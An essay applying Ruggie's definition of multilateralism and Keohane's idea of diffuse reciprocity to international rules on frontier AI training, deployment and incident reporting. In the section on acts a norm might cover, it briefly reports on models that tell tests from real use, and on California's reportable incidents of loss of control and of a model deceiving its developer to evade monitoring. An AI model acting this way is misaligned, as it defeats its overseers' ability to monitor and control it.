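# Ruggie's definition of multilateralism and the case for diffuse reciprocity in AI governance

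## Cooperation between governments and the AI activities at issue

In everyday use, multilateralism means that three or more governments coordinate their policies on matters such as trade or defence. In *Multilateralism* (1992), the political scientist John Ruggie proposed a stricter definition, which also requires general rules of conduct. He added that when such arrangements succeed, their members come to expect benefits that roughly even out over time, a pattern that Robert Keohane, another political scientist, called diffuse reciprocity. Both ideas grew out of the history of trade and military security. They matter for artificial intelligence (AI) because governments and companies are now arguing over who may build the most powerful systems and on what conditions, and they could settle this through general rules or separate bargains.

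### Agreements without an enforcer

A court can seize the property of a firm that breaks a contract, but no authority stands above governments to enforce their promises to each other. Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy. They mean only the lack of a common ruler, so a good deal of order is still possible. In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, the political scientist Kenneth Oye (1985) started from the puzzle that states often limit their own freedom of action when they expect to gain by it, even though nobody can make them keep their agreements.

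Anarchy follows from sovereignty. Keohane (1988), in *International Institutions*, took the legal meaning of sovereignty from a 1923 judgment, under which a sovereign state is subject to no other state and has exclusive powers within its jurisdiction. The United Nations Security Council can order sanctions, but the United States and China can each veto them, so the Council could not force either country to honour a promise about AI.

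Without a court, agreements between governments have to be enforced some other way. Keohane argues that common rules help by letting members watch one another, making behaviour easier to predict, and allowing each member to respond to a breach by withdrawing its own cooperation. Reputation may help too, though Keohane was unsure how much. A government can keep its word to one partner and break it to another, and it can often hide a breach. Historical research on government debt suggested that states which had defaulted did not pay higher interest afterwards. If reputation is that weak, cooperation depends heavily on whether members can see what the others are doing.

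Keohane also distinguished cooperation from harmony. In harmony, each party's policy happens to suit the others, so nobody has to adjust. A party cooperates when it changes its policy because others will change theirs. A company that would have tested its new AI model anyway is not cooperating by testing it, even if others welcome the test.

The terms "institution", "regime" and "international organization" recur in this literature. Keohane defines an institution as a persistent and connected set of rules that gives parties roles, limits what they do and shapes what they expect of each other. Diplomatic immunity is an example. No world police force protects embassies, but disapproval was almost universal when Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979. A regime is an institution for one subject. Stephen Krasner's article *Structural causes and regime consequences* gives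 the standard definition of a regime as the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures on which the parties' expectations converge in a given area. The agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons form a regime. An international organization is a body that can act, for instance by spending money or sending out inspectors, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does. Ruggie remarked that such bodies are easy to recognize by their headquarters, voting procedures and "generous pension plans".

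Proposals for AI governance often begin with the choice of organization. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) noted that UN Secretary-General António Guterres and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had called for something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, but they preferred a loose network of many bodies. Either design leaves open what the rules would be, since a large AI agency could spend its time administering one-off bargains, and governments could follow a general rule for years without an agency.

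### Training a model and putting it to use

The rules would apply to a fairly small number of industrial activities, chiefly the training run, in which a developer produces an AI model from data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the main stages. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the model's internal connections, called weights, whenever the model makes errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. In post-training, developers refine the model, for example by rewarding good outputs and penalizing bad ones.

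Compute is the computing power used to train and run an AI model. Engineers measure the total for a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Rule-makers can use this total to set legal thresholds. California's law on the largest AI developers, available as *California SB 53* (2025) in AGORA's online archive of AI legislation, defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later refinements.

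A threshold based on training compute goes out of date quickly. In July 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the largest known training run, for Grok 4, had used about 5×10^26 FLOP, and that training compute for leading language models had grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. If that pace held, a threshold set at the size of today's largest run would be a twenty-fifth of the size of the largest run two years later. Training compute has also become a poorer guide to what a model can do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they are used.

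Deployment means putting a trained model to use. It can be public, as when a company offers a chatbot on a website or charges other firms to connect their software to the model. It can also be internal, which *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines as making a system available only within the organization that developed it. The distinction is easy to miss because some lawmakers use the word only for the public kind. The California law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party and deals with internal use in separate provisions.

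Kwon and Casper give reasons why internal deployment matters even though the public never uses the model. Employees often work with versions that lack the usual refusals and filters, and a company may let an internal system read its private code, change experimental programs or launch further training runs. Companies also use their best models to build the next ones, so internal use affects which models the public gets later, and how soon. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported in November that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than any they had released. Their staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some thought training should stop. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

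A frontier developer is an organization that trains models at or near the highest current level of capability. Epoch AI counts OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories within Google and Meta as the best-resourced of these. California's definition uses only a compute threshold and covers anyone who has started a training run intended to exceed it.

### Acts that a standing norm might cover

A standing norm stays in force from case to case without being renegotiated. For AI, it could cover any of several acts. The choice of act matters a good deal because the acts differ in how much a developer gives up by complying and in how much outsiders can see.

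The earliest activity at issue is starting a very large training run. A developer has to arrange for the chips beforehand, so it has a fair idea of how much compute it will use, and a norm can apply before the model exists. Compliance could also hurt most at this stage, because a developer that holds back a run may fall behind one that does not.

A norm could instead require tests of, for example, whether a model can help somebody make a biological weapon or break into computer systems, but the science behind such tests is weak. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results before deployment do not reliably predict how a model will behave in real use. It adds that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. A duty to test is therefore of little use until the parties agree on who designs the tests and what counts as passing.

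Release is the easiest act to observe because it is public. A norm would probably have to treat its two forms differently. If a company runs the model on its own computers, it can withdraw the model or add safeguards later. If it publishes the weights for download instead, it cannot recall them, and users can remove the safeguards more easily.

Internal use of AI is harder for governments to observe than public products. Public products generate user reports, press coverage and outside research. Kwon and Casper point out that internal systems produce no such signals, and governments learn only what the company chooses to tell them. They contrast this with American nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site. Governments that adopted a norm on internal use would need some substitute for those inspectors, or they would have to take each other's word that they were complying.

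The last candidate is incident reporting. The California law, as AGORA reproduces it, is a useful model of the detail involved. Its "critical safety incidents" include death or injury after someone steals a model's weights or after the developer loses control of a model. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger. Reporting is a smaller sacrifice than giving up a training run, but between countries it raises a question California did not face, which is whether a government would tell a rival that its leading company had lost control of a model.

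### The parties

The United States and China matter most, because they are home to most of the companies that build leading models and together outspend the rest of the world on AI. The London research institute Chatham House argues that the United States has no incentive to limit its own industry by international agreement when it can regulate that industry at home. China, on the same account, objects mainly to verification, because it cannot accept giving outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes.

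The European Union has a comprehensive law, the AI Act, but few frontier developers to apply it to. Critics complain that the EU regulates AI without having a stake in it. Countries with little compute are a large and mixed group, and most rely on the United States or China for the technology. Chatham House finds that many prioritize access to chips, data and infrastructure over writing rules. Kerry and colleagues likewise describe poorer countries as eager to share in AI's benefits, and note that larger ones such as India and Brazil also have geopolitical ambitions.

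The leading AI companies decide what to train and when, but they do not sign treaties. When a government makes a promise about training, it is in practice promising to make its companies comply, and it may lack the staff, computers or legal powers to check whether they do. Chatham House stresses that companies have commercial reasons to resist costly rules. But Mills reports that Altman publicly praised a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development. A company that would refuse to stop alone may well accept a limit that also binds its competitors.

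### A rule and a deal

Suppose governments adopt a rule that anyone who wants to train a model above a set amount of compute must first pass outside tests. Because the new model does not exist yet, the tests would have to examine the developer's security and its earlier models. The rule does not name particular developers, so it applies to an American company, a Chinese company, and a country that builds its first large data centre ten years from now. It also applies when a competitor seems about to pull ahead, which is when a developer will least want to wait for the tests.

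Suppose a supplier offers one country advanced chips if it accepts certain terms this year, such as admitting inspectors and not passing the chips on. A neighbouring country might get better terms, or no offer. Next year the supplier can ask for more, and the buyer can look for another seller. Even if the supplier made deals like this with fifty countries, they would still be fifty separate arrangements.

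Two governments can conclude the deal quickly, and the supplier can enforce it by stopping deliveries. The testing rule has no enforcement mechanism as convenient. In return for waiting for the examiners, a developer gets only the expectation that its competitors will also wait when their turn comes, and that expectation is only as reliable as the developer's knowledge of what they are doing.

The burden would also be very uneven. Most states could sign the testing rule and never have to act on it, because nobody on their territory will train anything of that size. The burden would fall on a handful of companies in a few countries, above all the United States and China. The hard question for any general rule on AI is whether those governments would accept it and still apply it to their own companies in a year when doing so might mean losing the lead.

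## Ruggie's definition of multilateralism

### The objection to counting states

Fifty separate chip deals with fifty governments would count as multilateralism in the everyday sense, which Keohane also adopted in 1990. Ruggie called this definition nominal because it requires only that three or more states coordinate their policies. He objected to it in the article that opened a 1992 symposium on multilateralism in the journal International Organization, arguing that it includes arrangements scholars had traditionally treated as bilateral. His example was the League of the Three Emperors, part of the alliance system that the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck built in the late nineteenth century. The League had three members, but Ruggie considered it only a set of ordinary alliances.

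William Diebold, a specialist in trade policy, had met the same difficulty. Cordell Hull, the American secretary of state, and Hjalmar Schacht, who directed Nazi Germany's trade policy, both made bilateral agreements, yet Diebold insisted that their agreements were basically different. The difference could not be the number of governments involved, which was two in both cases. Ruggie concluded that the agreements set up different kinds of relations, and admitted that his own earlier writing on institutions had missed this.

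Ruggie also thought the United Nations used the word too narrowly. The UN calls an action "multilateral" only if a multilateral forum has authorized it, so a team of observers that several countries send to the Sinai outside the UN is only "multinational". This usage would exclude most of the history he cared about, because states followed general rules long before such forums existed. To find a better definition, he went back to what American officials had meant by the word when they planned the post-war order. They meant non-discrimination in trade and, in security, some form of collective defence against aggression.

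### The definition, clause by clause

Ruggie defines a multilateral institution as one that coordinates relations among three or more states according to "generalized" principles of conduct. These principles lay down how members should behave whenever "a class of actions" is at issue. They apply whatever each member's own interests happen to be, and whatever "strategic exigencies" a particular case brings.

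Ruggie's definition still requires at least three states, so he would not call an agreement between two superpowers on nuclear weapons multilateral, however general its rules. He set no higher minimum and warned against equating the multilateral form with worldwide membership, so a rule can be general within a group of five. The definition also presupposes an institution, which in Keohane's sense has to persist. The United States used the language of collective security when it led the coalition against Iraq in 1990 and 1991, but Ruggie left open whether anything permanent would come of it.

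A class of actions is a type of conduct that the parties can describe before they know who will engage in it, such as taxing an import or attacking a neighbour. Ruggie never says how broad the class has to be. Negotiators could write a rule in general language but draw the class so narrowly that it only ever covers one country's conduct, which would satisfy the wording of the definition but defeat its purpose.

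The clause about interests rules out terms that change with the identity or wishes of each party, such as a lower tariff for a friendly state than for others on the same product. It does not require altruism, and states may join for selfish reasons. Ruggie remarked that the United States hardly acted against its own interests when it promoted multilateral rules after 1945.

In Ruggie's definition, "strategic exigencies" are the pressures of the moment. Members of a collective security system have to respond to aggression whenever and wherever it occurs, even if the aggressor is a useful trading partner or the victim is unpopular. A rule that every member may suspend whenever it feels threatened meets the condition about interests, because it treats all members alike, but fails the one about exigencies. A rule can also fail only the condition about interests, for example if it holds in every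 crisis but exempts one country by name.

### Schacht's trade deals and the GATT

Schacht's New Plan, which took effect in 1934, is Ruggie's model of bilateralism. The German state negotiated the goods, quantities and prices of trade with each foreign partner. Germany often deliberately bought more from a partner than it sold there. This left the partner with claims on Germany, which it had to use up by investing in Germany or buying German goods at inflated prices. Ruggie describes these partners as doubly dependent.

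Germany cleared payments separately with each trading partner. A German importer paid marks to the Reichsbank, Germany's central bank, and the foreign seller received its own currency from its country's central bank. No foreign exchange changed hands, the exchange rates were artificial, and the two governments negotiated the total amount that could pass through the clearing account. A country that earned money by selling to Germany could not freely spend it elsewhere.

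Germany used the scheme mainly with smaller and weaker states in East Central Europe, the Balkans and Latin America, though it also had limited agreements with Britain and the United States. The design didn't restrict it to these countries, and Ruggie imagined it covering the whole globe, with Germany at the centre of a web of agreements. Even then, each agreement would have applied to one partner and one product at a time.

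The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main body of trade rules after the Second World War, is a harder case for the definition, because its members also negotiated many of their tariff cuts in pairs. The GATT differed from Schacht's agreements in its most-favoured-nation (MFN) treatment, under which a concession to one member went to all. If Canada agreed with Japan to lower its tariff on cameras from 20 to 10 per cent, the lower rate would also apply to cameras from every other member. A price Schacht agreed for Romanian wheat gave Hungary no right to the same price.

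The definition therefore concerns how far a rule reaches, not how the parties arrived at it. Nineteenth-century free trade, which Ruggie counts among the best examples of multilateralism, began when Britain lowered its tariffs unilaterally, and it spread through two-country treaties with MFN clauses. The United States and China could likewise draft an AI rule together and later make it multilateral by letting other states join on the same terms.

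### Alliances, collective security and NATO

In a traditional alliance, state A promises to help B if C attacks. In a collective security system, A also promises to help C if B attacks. A therefore cannot treat B as a friend and C as an enemy in advance, since either might attack. The British writer Arthur Salter called such a system a permanent potential alliance "against the unknown enemy", and Ruggie added that it also acts on behalf of an unknown victim. Members respond to an attack with diplomacy, then economic sanctions, and finally force. The prospect of this response should deter any rational attacker.

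No pure collective security system has ever existed, and the generality of such a system makes it hard to accept. Ruggie thought this generality, which an alliance lacks, doomed the League of Nations in the US Senate. Senator Henry Cabot Lodge feared limitless entanglements and preferred a stronger, more specific guarantee to France against Germany, which was in effect the bilateral form.

Ruggie calls the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), which dates from 1949, a truncated version of collective security. It formally opposed any attacker, but in practice it opposed the Soviet Union. Ruggie found two general principles among its members: an attack on Norway counted the same as an attack on Britain, and the response had to be collective and unconditional. In a study of NATO in the same issue of International Organization, Steve Weber likewise found that security within the alliance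 was indivisible and its outer borders equally inviolable, although the allies did not share decision-making power equally.

Calling the obligation "unconditional" goes too far, though, because Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty obliges each ally to assist a victim by taking "such action as it deems necessary", which leaves the kind and amount of help to national judgement. Ruggie himself mentioned France's absence from the unified command and American control of nuclear weapons as further complications. NATO fits his definition well in terms of whom members must help, but less well in terms of how much they must do.

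### Empires, orders, regimes and organizations

Empire is a third way of organizing relations between states, besides bilateralism and multilateralism. It can also coordinate three or more states, but it does so by denying the sovereignty of those it rules. An imperial government could apply one uniform law to twenty territories without making the arrangement multilateral, because the territories are not parties to it. Imperial and bilateral arrangements can be hard to tell apart, and Ruggie noted that the more predatory Nazi arrangements came very close to the imperial form.

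Ruggie called it "egregiously erroneous" to assume, as many scholars did, that international regimes are multilateral by nature. Schacht's system was bilateralist but still met Krasner's definition of a regime. A regime becomes multilateral when its rules are general in content, as when a trade regime includes the MFN norm and procedures that its members have approved together.

The same goes for broader and narrower arrangements. An international order, meaning the overall pattern of relations in a field such as the world economy or the sea, is multilateral if it bars exclusive blocs and spheres of influence. Bismarck's security order in Europe was not multilateral. International organizations are not always multilateral either. The Comintern, through which Moscow directed foreign communist parties, had members in many countries but ran on Leninist principles.

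### Indivisibility and diffuse reciprocity

Ruggie draws two corollaries from the definition, and they differ in logical standing. Indivisibility follows directly. If a rule covers a class of actions regardless of who is involved, members have to treat anything in that class that happens to one of them as concerning them all. Ruggie insists that indivisibility is a social construction, not a technical condition. Peace is not naturally indivisible, since a war in one region can leave another untouched, but states make it so by behaving as if it were. Similarly, the GATT's members made trade indivisible by following the MFN norm.

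Ruggie does accept that nuclear weapons and economic interdependence probably influence what states choose to treat as indivisible. These conditions do not settle the choice, however, and the same applies to AI. The argument that an accident with one country's AI model could harm everyone may be correct, and it gives governments a reason to treat the danger as a common concern, but they still have to decide to do so.

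Ruggie is more cautious about diffuse reciprocity, the expectation that benefits will even out. He writes that successful cases of multilateralism "appear to generate" it among their members. This is a historical observation about what multilateral arrangements produce once they work. An agreement could fail to produce diffuse reciprocity and still be multilateral, although it perhaps would not remain so for long.

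The wording matters to anyone who proposes an AI regime that would "rest on" diffuse reciprocity. Taken literally, the proposal requires members to expect diffuse reciprocity from the start, but on Ruggie's account they acquire that expectation through the arrangement itself. Something else has to sustain the regime in its early years, and his cases suggest what it might be. The powers that cooperated after 1815 shared a recent memory of Napoleon, and Britain showed that it would bear the costs of an open trading order before others had committed themselves.

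Ruggie is not entirely consistent on this point. On the Concert of Europe, the great-power system that followed Napoleon's defeat, he quotes the political scientist Robert Jervis, who held that the system could work only if each state believed its sacrifices would bring a long-run return. That makes the expectation sound like a precondition. Later, Ruggie suggests that an arrangement should last longer while the expectation holds, because members who do not demand equal rewards in every round can accept a loss now for a gain later, or a loss in one field for a gain in another. The passages are compatible if some trust exists at the start, successful cooperation turns it into a settled expectation, and that expectation then helps to sustain the arrangement. On that reading, a regime can come to depend on diffuse reciprocity, but it would be unwise to count on it from the start.

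States can also stop expecting diffuse reciprocity while the rules are still in force. In *John Gerard Ruggie, de la nécessité du multilatéralisme*, Ramel and Tordjman argue that the second Trump administration no longer believes in diffuse reciprocity and threatens to withdraw when gains are not immediate. If they are right, one of the two governments that matter most for AI currently judges each of its agreements separately.

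### Where multilateral solutions have appeared

Ruggie sorted the history of the multilateral form by the problem states were trying to solve. The oldest cases concern property rights, meaning what belongs to each state. Early modern states tried to claim exclusive control of the oceans, and Spain and Portugal tried to divide the trade routes to the Far East between themselves. These attempts failed because a state cannot uphold a claim for long if other states refuse to recognize it.

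The jurist Hugo Grotius set out the eventual solution early in the seventeenth century. Each coastal state got a strip of sea, and the rest was open to all. Custom set the strip at three miles, the range of a cannon on land. The same rule applied to every state, but the benefits were far from equal, since states with longer coastlines got more sea and landlocked states got none. Diplomatic immunity has a similar history. States first tried arrangements that varied with the religion and rank of rulers, and later settled on a general rule.

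Ruggie found that multilateral regimes and organizations have been most common for coordination problems, in which states care less about which rule they adopt than about all adopting the same one. International telegraphy was one such problem. In the mid-nineteenth century, a telegram from Paris to the Grand Duchy of Baden stopped at Strasbourg, where a French clerk wrote it out by hand and passed it across a table to a German colleague, who translated it and sent it on. As traffic grew, governments replaced this procedure with bilateral treaties, but these soon proved inadequate too. In 1865 they founded the International Telegraph Union, with common rules on lines, codes, languages and charges, a permanent secretariat, and regular conferences to revise the rules.

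Collaboration problems are harder than coordination problems because each state gains if all comply but also has a reason to cheat or leave the burden to others. Multilateral solutions to them have been the rarest. Ruggie found only a few from before 1945, chiefly the Concert of Europe in security, and free trade and the gold standard in economics. AI governance contains both types of problem. Agreeing on a common format for incident reports is mostly a coordination problem. Limiting very large training runs is a collaboration problem, because a developer gains most when its rivals observe the limit and it does not.

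The Concert is a useful case because its members were rivals. From 1815 to 1854, the five leading powers (Austria, Britain, France, Prussia and Russia) refrained from exploiting one another's temporary weaknesses and rarely used force to settle their differences. They jointly guaranteed the neutrality of Belgium and Greece, which removed the temptation to compete for those territories. They had no formal organization, but according to Ruggie, regular consultations limited cheating by allowing the powers to share intelligence and question each other's intentions.

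The Concert meets the definition only in part, and Ruggie claims only that it "exhibited elements of the multilateral form". The five powers accepted a duty to respond to aggression, including by one of themselves, which is a general rule. But they never specified how they would respond, and they decided each case by informal consensus. Smaller states had no comparable part in those decisions, even the ones about them. The system weakened as the memory of Napoleon faded, and more sharply after the revolutions of 1848, which broke the powers' agreement on what made a government legitimate.

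Ruggie also thought multilateral solutions to property problems seem inevitable in the long run. Reus-Smit (1997), in *The Constitutional Structure of International Society and the Nature of Fundamental Institutions*, objected that the ancient Greek city-states also had to stabilize their territorial rights but relied for centuries on third-party arbitration instead. The objection doesn't affect Ruggie's definition, but it weakens his prediction, since states with much the same problem can evidently settle on a different institution.

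### Objections and refinements

Caporaso (1992), in *International relations theory and multilateralism*, asked why scholars had paid so little attention to multilateralism when most important international problems involve many countries. He suspected that the theories they used were part of the reason. If a theory starts from isolated states with fixed aims, it is hard to explain why those states would accept a rule that disregards their aims in particular cases. Caporaso therefore also examined theories that give more weight to communication between states and to the institutions in which they already operate.

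Among other evidence, he discussed laboratory experiments by John Orbell, Robyn Dawes and Alphons van de Kragt in which members of a group could promise each other to cooperate. Groups that made promises cooperated more than groups that made none only when every member had promised. If the same is true of governments, a general rule may achieve little when one important government refuses to commit to it. The finding is only suggestive, however, because people in a laboratory risk much less than states do.

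Caporaso's criticism would count against Ruggie if he had offered an explanation of multilateralism, but he had not. In his conclusion, Ruggie disclaims any theory and observes that "we cannot explain what we have not first described". That is a fair defence, though it also means his definition can only classify an agreement, not predict whether states will sign it.

Kahler (1992), in *Multilateralism with small and large numbers* (*International Organization*), interpreted the generalized principles as expressing an impulse to universality, since the requirements for joining the post-war economic bodies were low enough for poor and weak states to meet. But small groups of great powers formed the core of most of these regimes, a pattern he called minilateralism. He added that the regimes frequently violated multilateral norms.

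Ruggie did not object to the small groups, and cited them to explain how bodies with many members reach decisions. A few states can draft and run a rule that binds them on the same terms as everyone else. Frequent violations are harder to reconcile with his definition. The best reply is that Ruggie was giving formal definitions and did not expect actual cases to conform fully, and that violations could not be identified without such a standard. Still, if the strongest members routinely break a rule, its text is a poor guide to the institution, and anyone applying the definition has to look at practice too.

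Kahler believed in 1992 that great-power management was becoming inadequate in several fields, and that large negotiations could succeed with the right voting rules and delegation. Practice has since moved partly toward smaller and less formal groups. *New Multilateralism* (2021) describes extensive coordination in temporary, voluntary and often minilateral frameworks alongside the formal bodies. Allen and Yuen (2026) see small ad hoc groups as one alternative now that changes in great-power politics have made cooperation through formal institutions less likely. Such a group could adopt general rules or strike one-off bargains, and we cannot infer which from its size.

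Martin (1992), in *Interests, power, and multilateralism*, raises the most serious difficulty for limits on AI. She adds two types of problem to coordination and collaboration. In a suasion problem, one strong state gains enough to act alone and has to induce the others to contribute. In an assurance problem, every state prefers to comply if it can trust the others to comply. Martin argues that multilateral norms can work well for coordination but not for collaboration. To deter a state that has a reason to cheat, the others must be able to identify cheats and withdraw benefits from them specifically. Norms of unconditional cooperation, under which members don't balance accounts case by case, make this harder.

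Ruggie's definition contains part of an answer, because penalties can follow general rules. His sketch of a collective security regime includes uniform rules for the use of sanctions against aggression. Similarly, a rule that withholds benefits from any member that cheats applies regardless of who the member is. Martin also conceded, as Reus-Smit notes, that in the abstract the outcomes remain "indeterminate", with more than one feasible solution for each problem.

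General rules and enforcement can therefore go together in principle, but someone must still be willing to impose the general penalty on a powerful member. Martin also expects powerful states to find multilateral arrangements more attractive when they value the future highly. That is discouraging if governments come to believe the next few years will decide who leads in AI.

### Four questions for any agreement

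Ruggie's definition and the problems raised by these cases and critics can be turned into four questions to ask about both an agreement's text and what the parties have done under it.

1. Whom does it bind? At least three parties must owe duties under it. Parties that only receive benefits, or only endorse the aims, do not count towards the three.
2. What class of acts does it cover? The text should describe a type of conduct that outsiders could recognize when it occurs, whoever engages in it.
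3. How much discretion does it leave? A duty is weak if each party judges for itself what the duty requires, as in NATO's Article 5, and weaker still if a party may excuse itself when circumstances turn against it.
4. Which particular parties does it except? The UN Security Council's power to enforce the peace is general in its wording, but each of the five permanent members can veto its use.

The answers will usually be matters of degree. None of the questions is about diffuse reciprocity, because it develops over time and nobody can judge it from a text.

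A rule can impose uneven burdens without making an exception in the sense of the fourth question. The rule on territorial seas gave landlocked states nothing, but it applied to every state. A compute threshold that now covers only a handful of developers is general in the same way if it will also cover anyone else who crosses it. The threshold would be more suspect if it were set just above the largest training run in one signatory's territory and just below the largest in its rival's.

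## Specific and diffuse reciprocity

A landlocked state gains no waters of its own by accepting the law of the sea, but it may accept anyway if it expects to do better under other rules or in later years. Ruggie called this expectation diffuse reciprocity, a term he took from Keohane's *Reciprocity in International Relations* (1986). At the time, reciprocity was a popular answer to the problem of cooperating without an enforcer, but writers on trade, diplomacy, game theory and social life meant different things by it.

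### Keohane's distinction and its sources

In any kind of reciprocity, what each party does depends on what the others have done, and the things they exchange are of roughly equal value. In specific reciprocity, the parties apply both requirements strictly. Keohane defines it in his International Organization abstract as exchanges of "items of equivalent value between specified partners". For example, two governments practise specific reciprocity when each releases five captured spies on the same bridge on the same morning.

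In diffuse reciprocity, the parties measure equivalence more loosely, may think of their partners as a group, and rely on norms of obligation. A village fire brigade works this way. A farmer who helps to save a neighbour's barn expects the brigade to come if his own barn burns, though that neighbour may not be among those who come. Most members never have a fire, so the help they give and receive never balances exactly. Keohane remarked that this kind of cooperation depends on whether the group as a whole keeps functioning, not on how particular individuals behave. The farmer can tolerate one lazy neighbour, but he has less reason to help once the brigade is failing.

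Keohane said the sociologist Peter Blau had suggested the distinction to him. In *Exchange and Power in Social Life* (1964), Blau distinguished economic from social exchange. In an economic exchange, the parties specify the benefits precisely and need no trust. Social exchange is a series of favours over time, within a general pattern of obligation. For example, a dinner guest is obliged to return the favour, but nobody specifies how or when.

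The anthropologist Marshall Sahlins had drawn a similar line in *Stone Age Economics* (1972) between "balanced" and "generalized" reciprocity. Keohane noted that Sahlins differed in regarding generalized exchange as at least supposedly altruistic. Diffuse reciprocity doesn't require altruism, since the farmer may care only about his own barn.

Alvin Gouldner, another sociologist, supplied the idea of obligation in a 1960 article on the norm of reciprocity. *Idealized versus Real-Life Reciprocity* (Komter, 2014) describes the article as the first attempt to clarify a concept that earlier social scientists had used without defining. Gouldner distinguished reciprocity as a pattern of exchange from reciprocity as a general moral norm. Either can exist without the other, since enemies may swap prisoners without feeling any obligation, and people who feel obliged may fail to repay.

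Blau refused to connect reciprocity with norms because he took norms to be moral codes that override self-interest. Keohane avoided the problem by defining norms as standards of behaviour, some of which even egoists could follow. His definition makes diffuse reciprocity conceivable among self-interested governments, but it does not explain why such a government would honour an obligation once its burdens outweigh its benefits.

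Outsiders can also find it hard to see that two sides have exchanged equal value. Keohane discussed relations between patrons and clients in which the patron hands over more goods than he receives, so he seems to be losing if one counts only the goods. Theorists of social exchange answer that the client makes up the difference with political deference, which the patron can later turn into wealth.

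### Feuds, disputed accounts and exploitation

The main advantage of specific reciprocity is that it requires very little trust, because each party soon finds out whether the other has delivered and can stop if it has not. Keohane therefore thought it suitable where both sides could gain from cooperating but norms of obligation are weak, as he believed they usually are in world politics. Even so, *Exchange and Reciprocity in International Negotiations* points out that the party that moves first in a sequential exchange risks exploitation and must trust the other. Exchanging simultaneously, as when two spies cross a bridge at the same time, reduces that risk.

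Specific reciprocity can lead to feuds, because a party that returns harm for harm believes it is repaying an earlier offence, while its opponent may see a new one that calls for retaliation. Responding in kind can also be morally impossible. Keohane gives the example of June 1985, when Shiite militants hijacked an American airliner. Many ethical doctrines would have condemned the United States for seizing innocent Shiites in response. Where adversaries hold very different standards, strict reciprocity may be impossible.

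The parties may also fail to agree on what counts as equal, because each tends to overrate what it gives. Suppose two governments make concessions that an outsider would value at 9 each, but each government values its own at 10 and the other's at 8. Each will see an even bargain as a loss of 2 and may walk away. Trade negotiators can at least argue over import figures, but nobody has a comparable measure of what a government gives up by delaying a training run or reporting an accident.

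A demand for matching concessions can also delay measures that would benefit a country even if others did not reciprocate. Arthur Dunkel, the head of the GATT, complained in 1984 that the search for reciprocity was threatening to set back freer trade. He saw no economic sense in a country keeping barriers that burdened its own economy merely because others kept theirs. Keohane replied that keeping them might still be politically prudent, since a government that withholds tariff cuts may induce others to make theirs sooner.

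Diffuse reciprocity avoids much of this accounting, and so allows deals that strict balancing would rule out. Suppose that three parties consider a series of three joint decisions, with the following gains compared to doing nothing:

| Round | Party A | Party B | Party C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The parties gain unequally in each round but equally in total. If each party insists on equal gains in every round, B and C will reject the first decision, A and C the second, and A and B the third. All three then end with 0 instead of 6, although nobody would have lost anything in any round. A party that looks only at its total has no reason to object to any of the decisions.

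If the rounds were instead separate subjects, such as security tests, access to chips and incident reports, the parties could negotiate all three as a package. They would need less trust, because each could check the whole package before signing. Diffuse reciprocity is most useful where the parties cannot specify the package in advance.

The example is favourable to diffuse reciprocity, though, because even the parties that benefit least gain a little in each round. If every 1 becomes minus 1, so that helping another party means a loss, each party still gains 2 in total over the three rounds. But A has 4 after the first round and would lose 2 over the next two. If the series ends after the third round, A does best by leaving after the first, and B and C each lose 1 and get nothing in return. Keohane counted this exposure to exploitation against diffuse reciprocity. An obligation to the group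 might keep A from leaving, and so might the prospect of further rounds.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists use the prisoner's dilemma to study the effect of further rounds. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. A player gets T for defecting while the other cooperates, R if both cooperate, P if both defect, and S for cooperating while the other defects. The payoffs are ordered T > R > P > S, for example 5, 3, 1 and 0.

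A player who defects gets 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. When they play only once, both therefore defect and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating. A limit on training runs is a collaboration problem with much the same structure.

Crescenzi, Best and Kwon (2010), in *Reciprocity in International Studies*, explain how repetition can change the result. If the players do not know when their dealings will end, and care enough about later rounds, the threat of punishment can make cheating unprofitable. Under the harshest such threat, called grim trigger, a player cooperates until somebody defects and then defects forever.

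How much the players must care follows from a short calculation. Let w, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a player gives to the next round compared with the present one. It reflects both the player's patience and the chance that there will be a next round. A player that always cooperates receives

R + wR + w²R + … = R/(1 − w).

A player that defects now receives T once and P in every later round, which comes to

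T + wP/(1 − w).

Cooperating is at least as good when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − w) gives R ≥ (1 − w)T + wP, and rearranging gives

w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. At that weight, cooperation and cheating are both worth 6. If w is 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 and cheating 14. If w is 0.3, cooperation is worth about 4.3 and cheating about 5.4, so the threat does not deter cheating.

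A bigger gain from cheating raises the threshold, and a harsher punishment lowers it. A known final round removes cooperation altogether if the players are perfectly informed. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so both players defect in it. Since they will defect then whatever happens, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before either, and so on back to the start. But Keohane mentioned a 1982 finding by David Kreps and Robert Wilson that even a little uncertainty of the right kind about the other player can make reciprocity rational in a game of fixed length.

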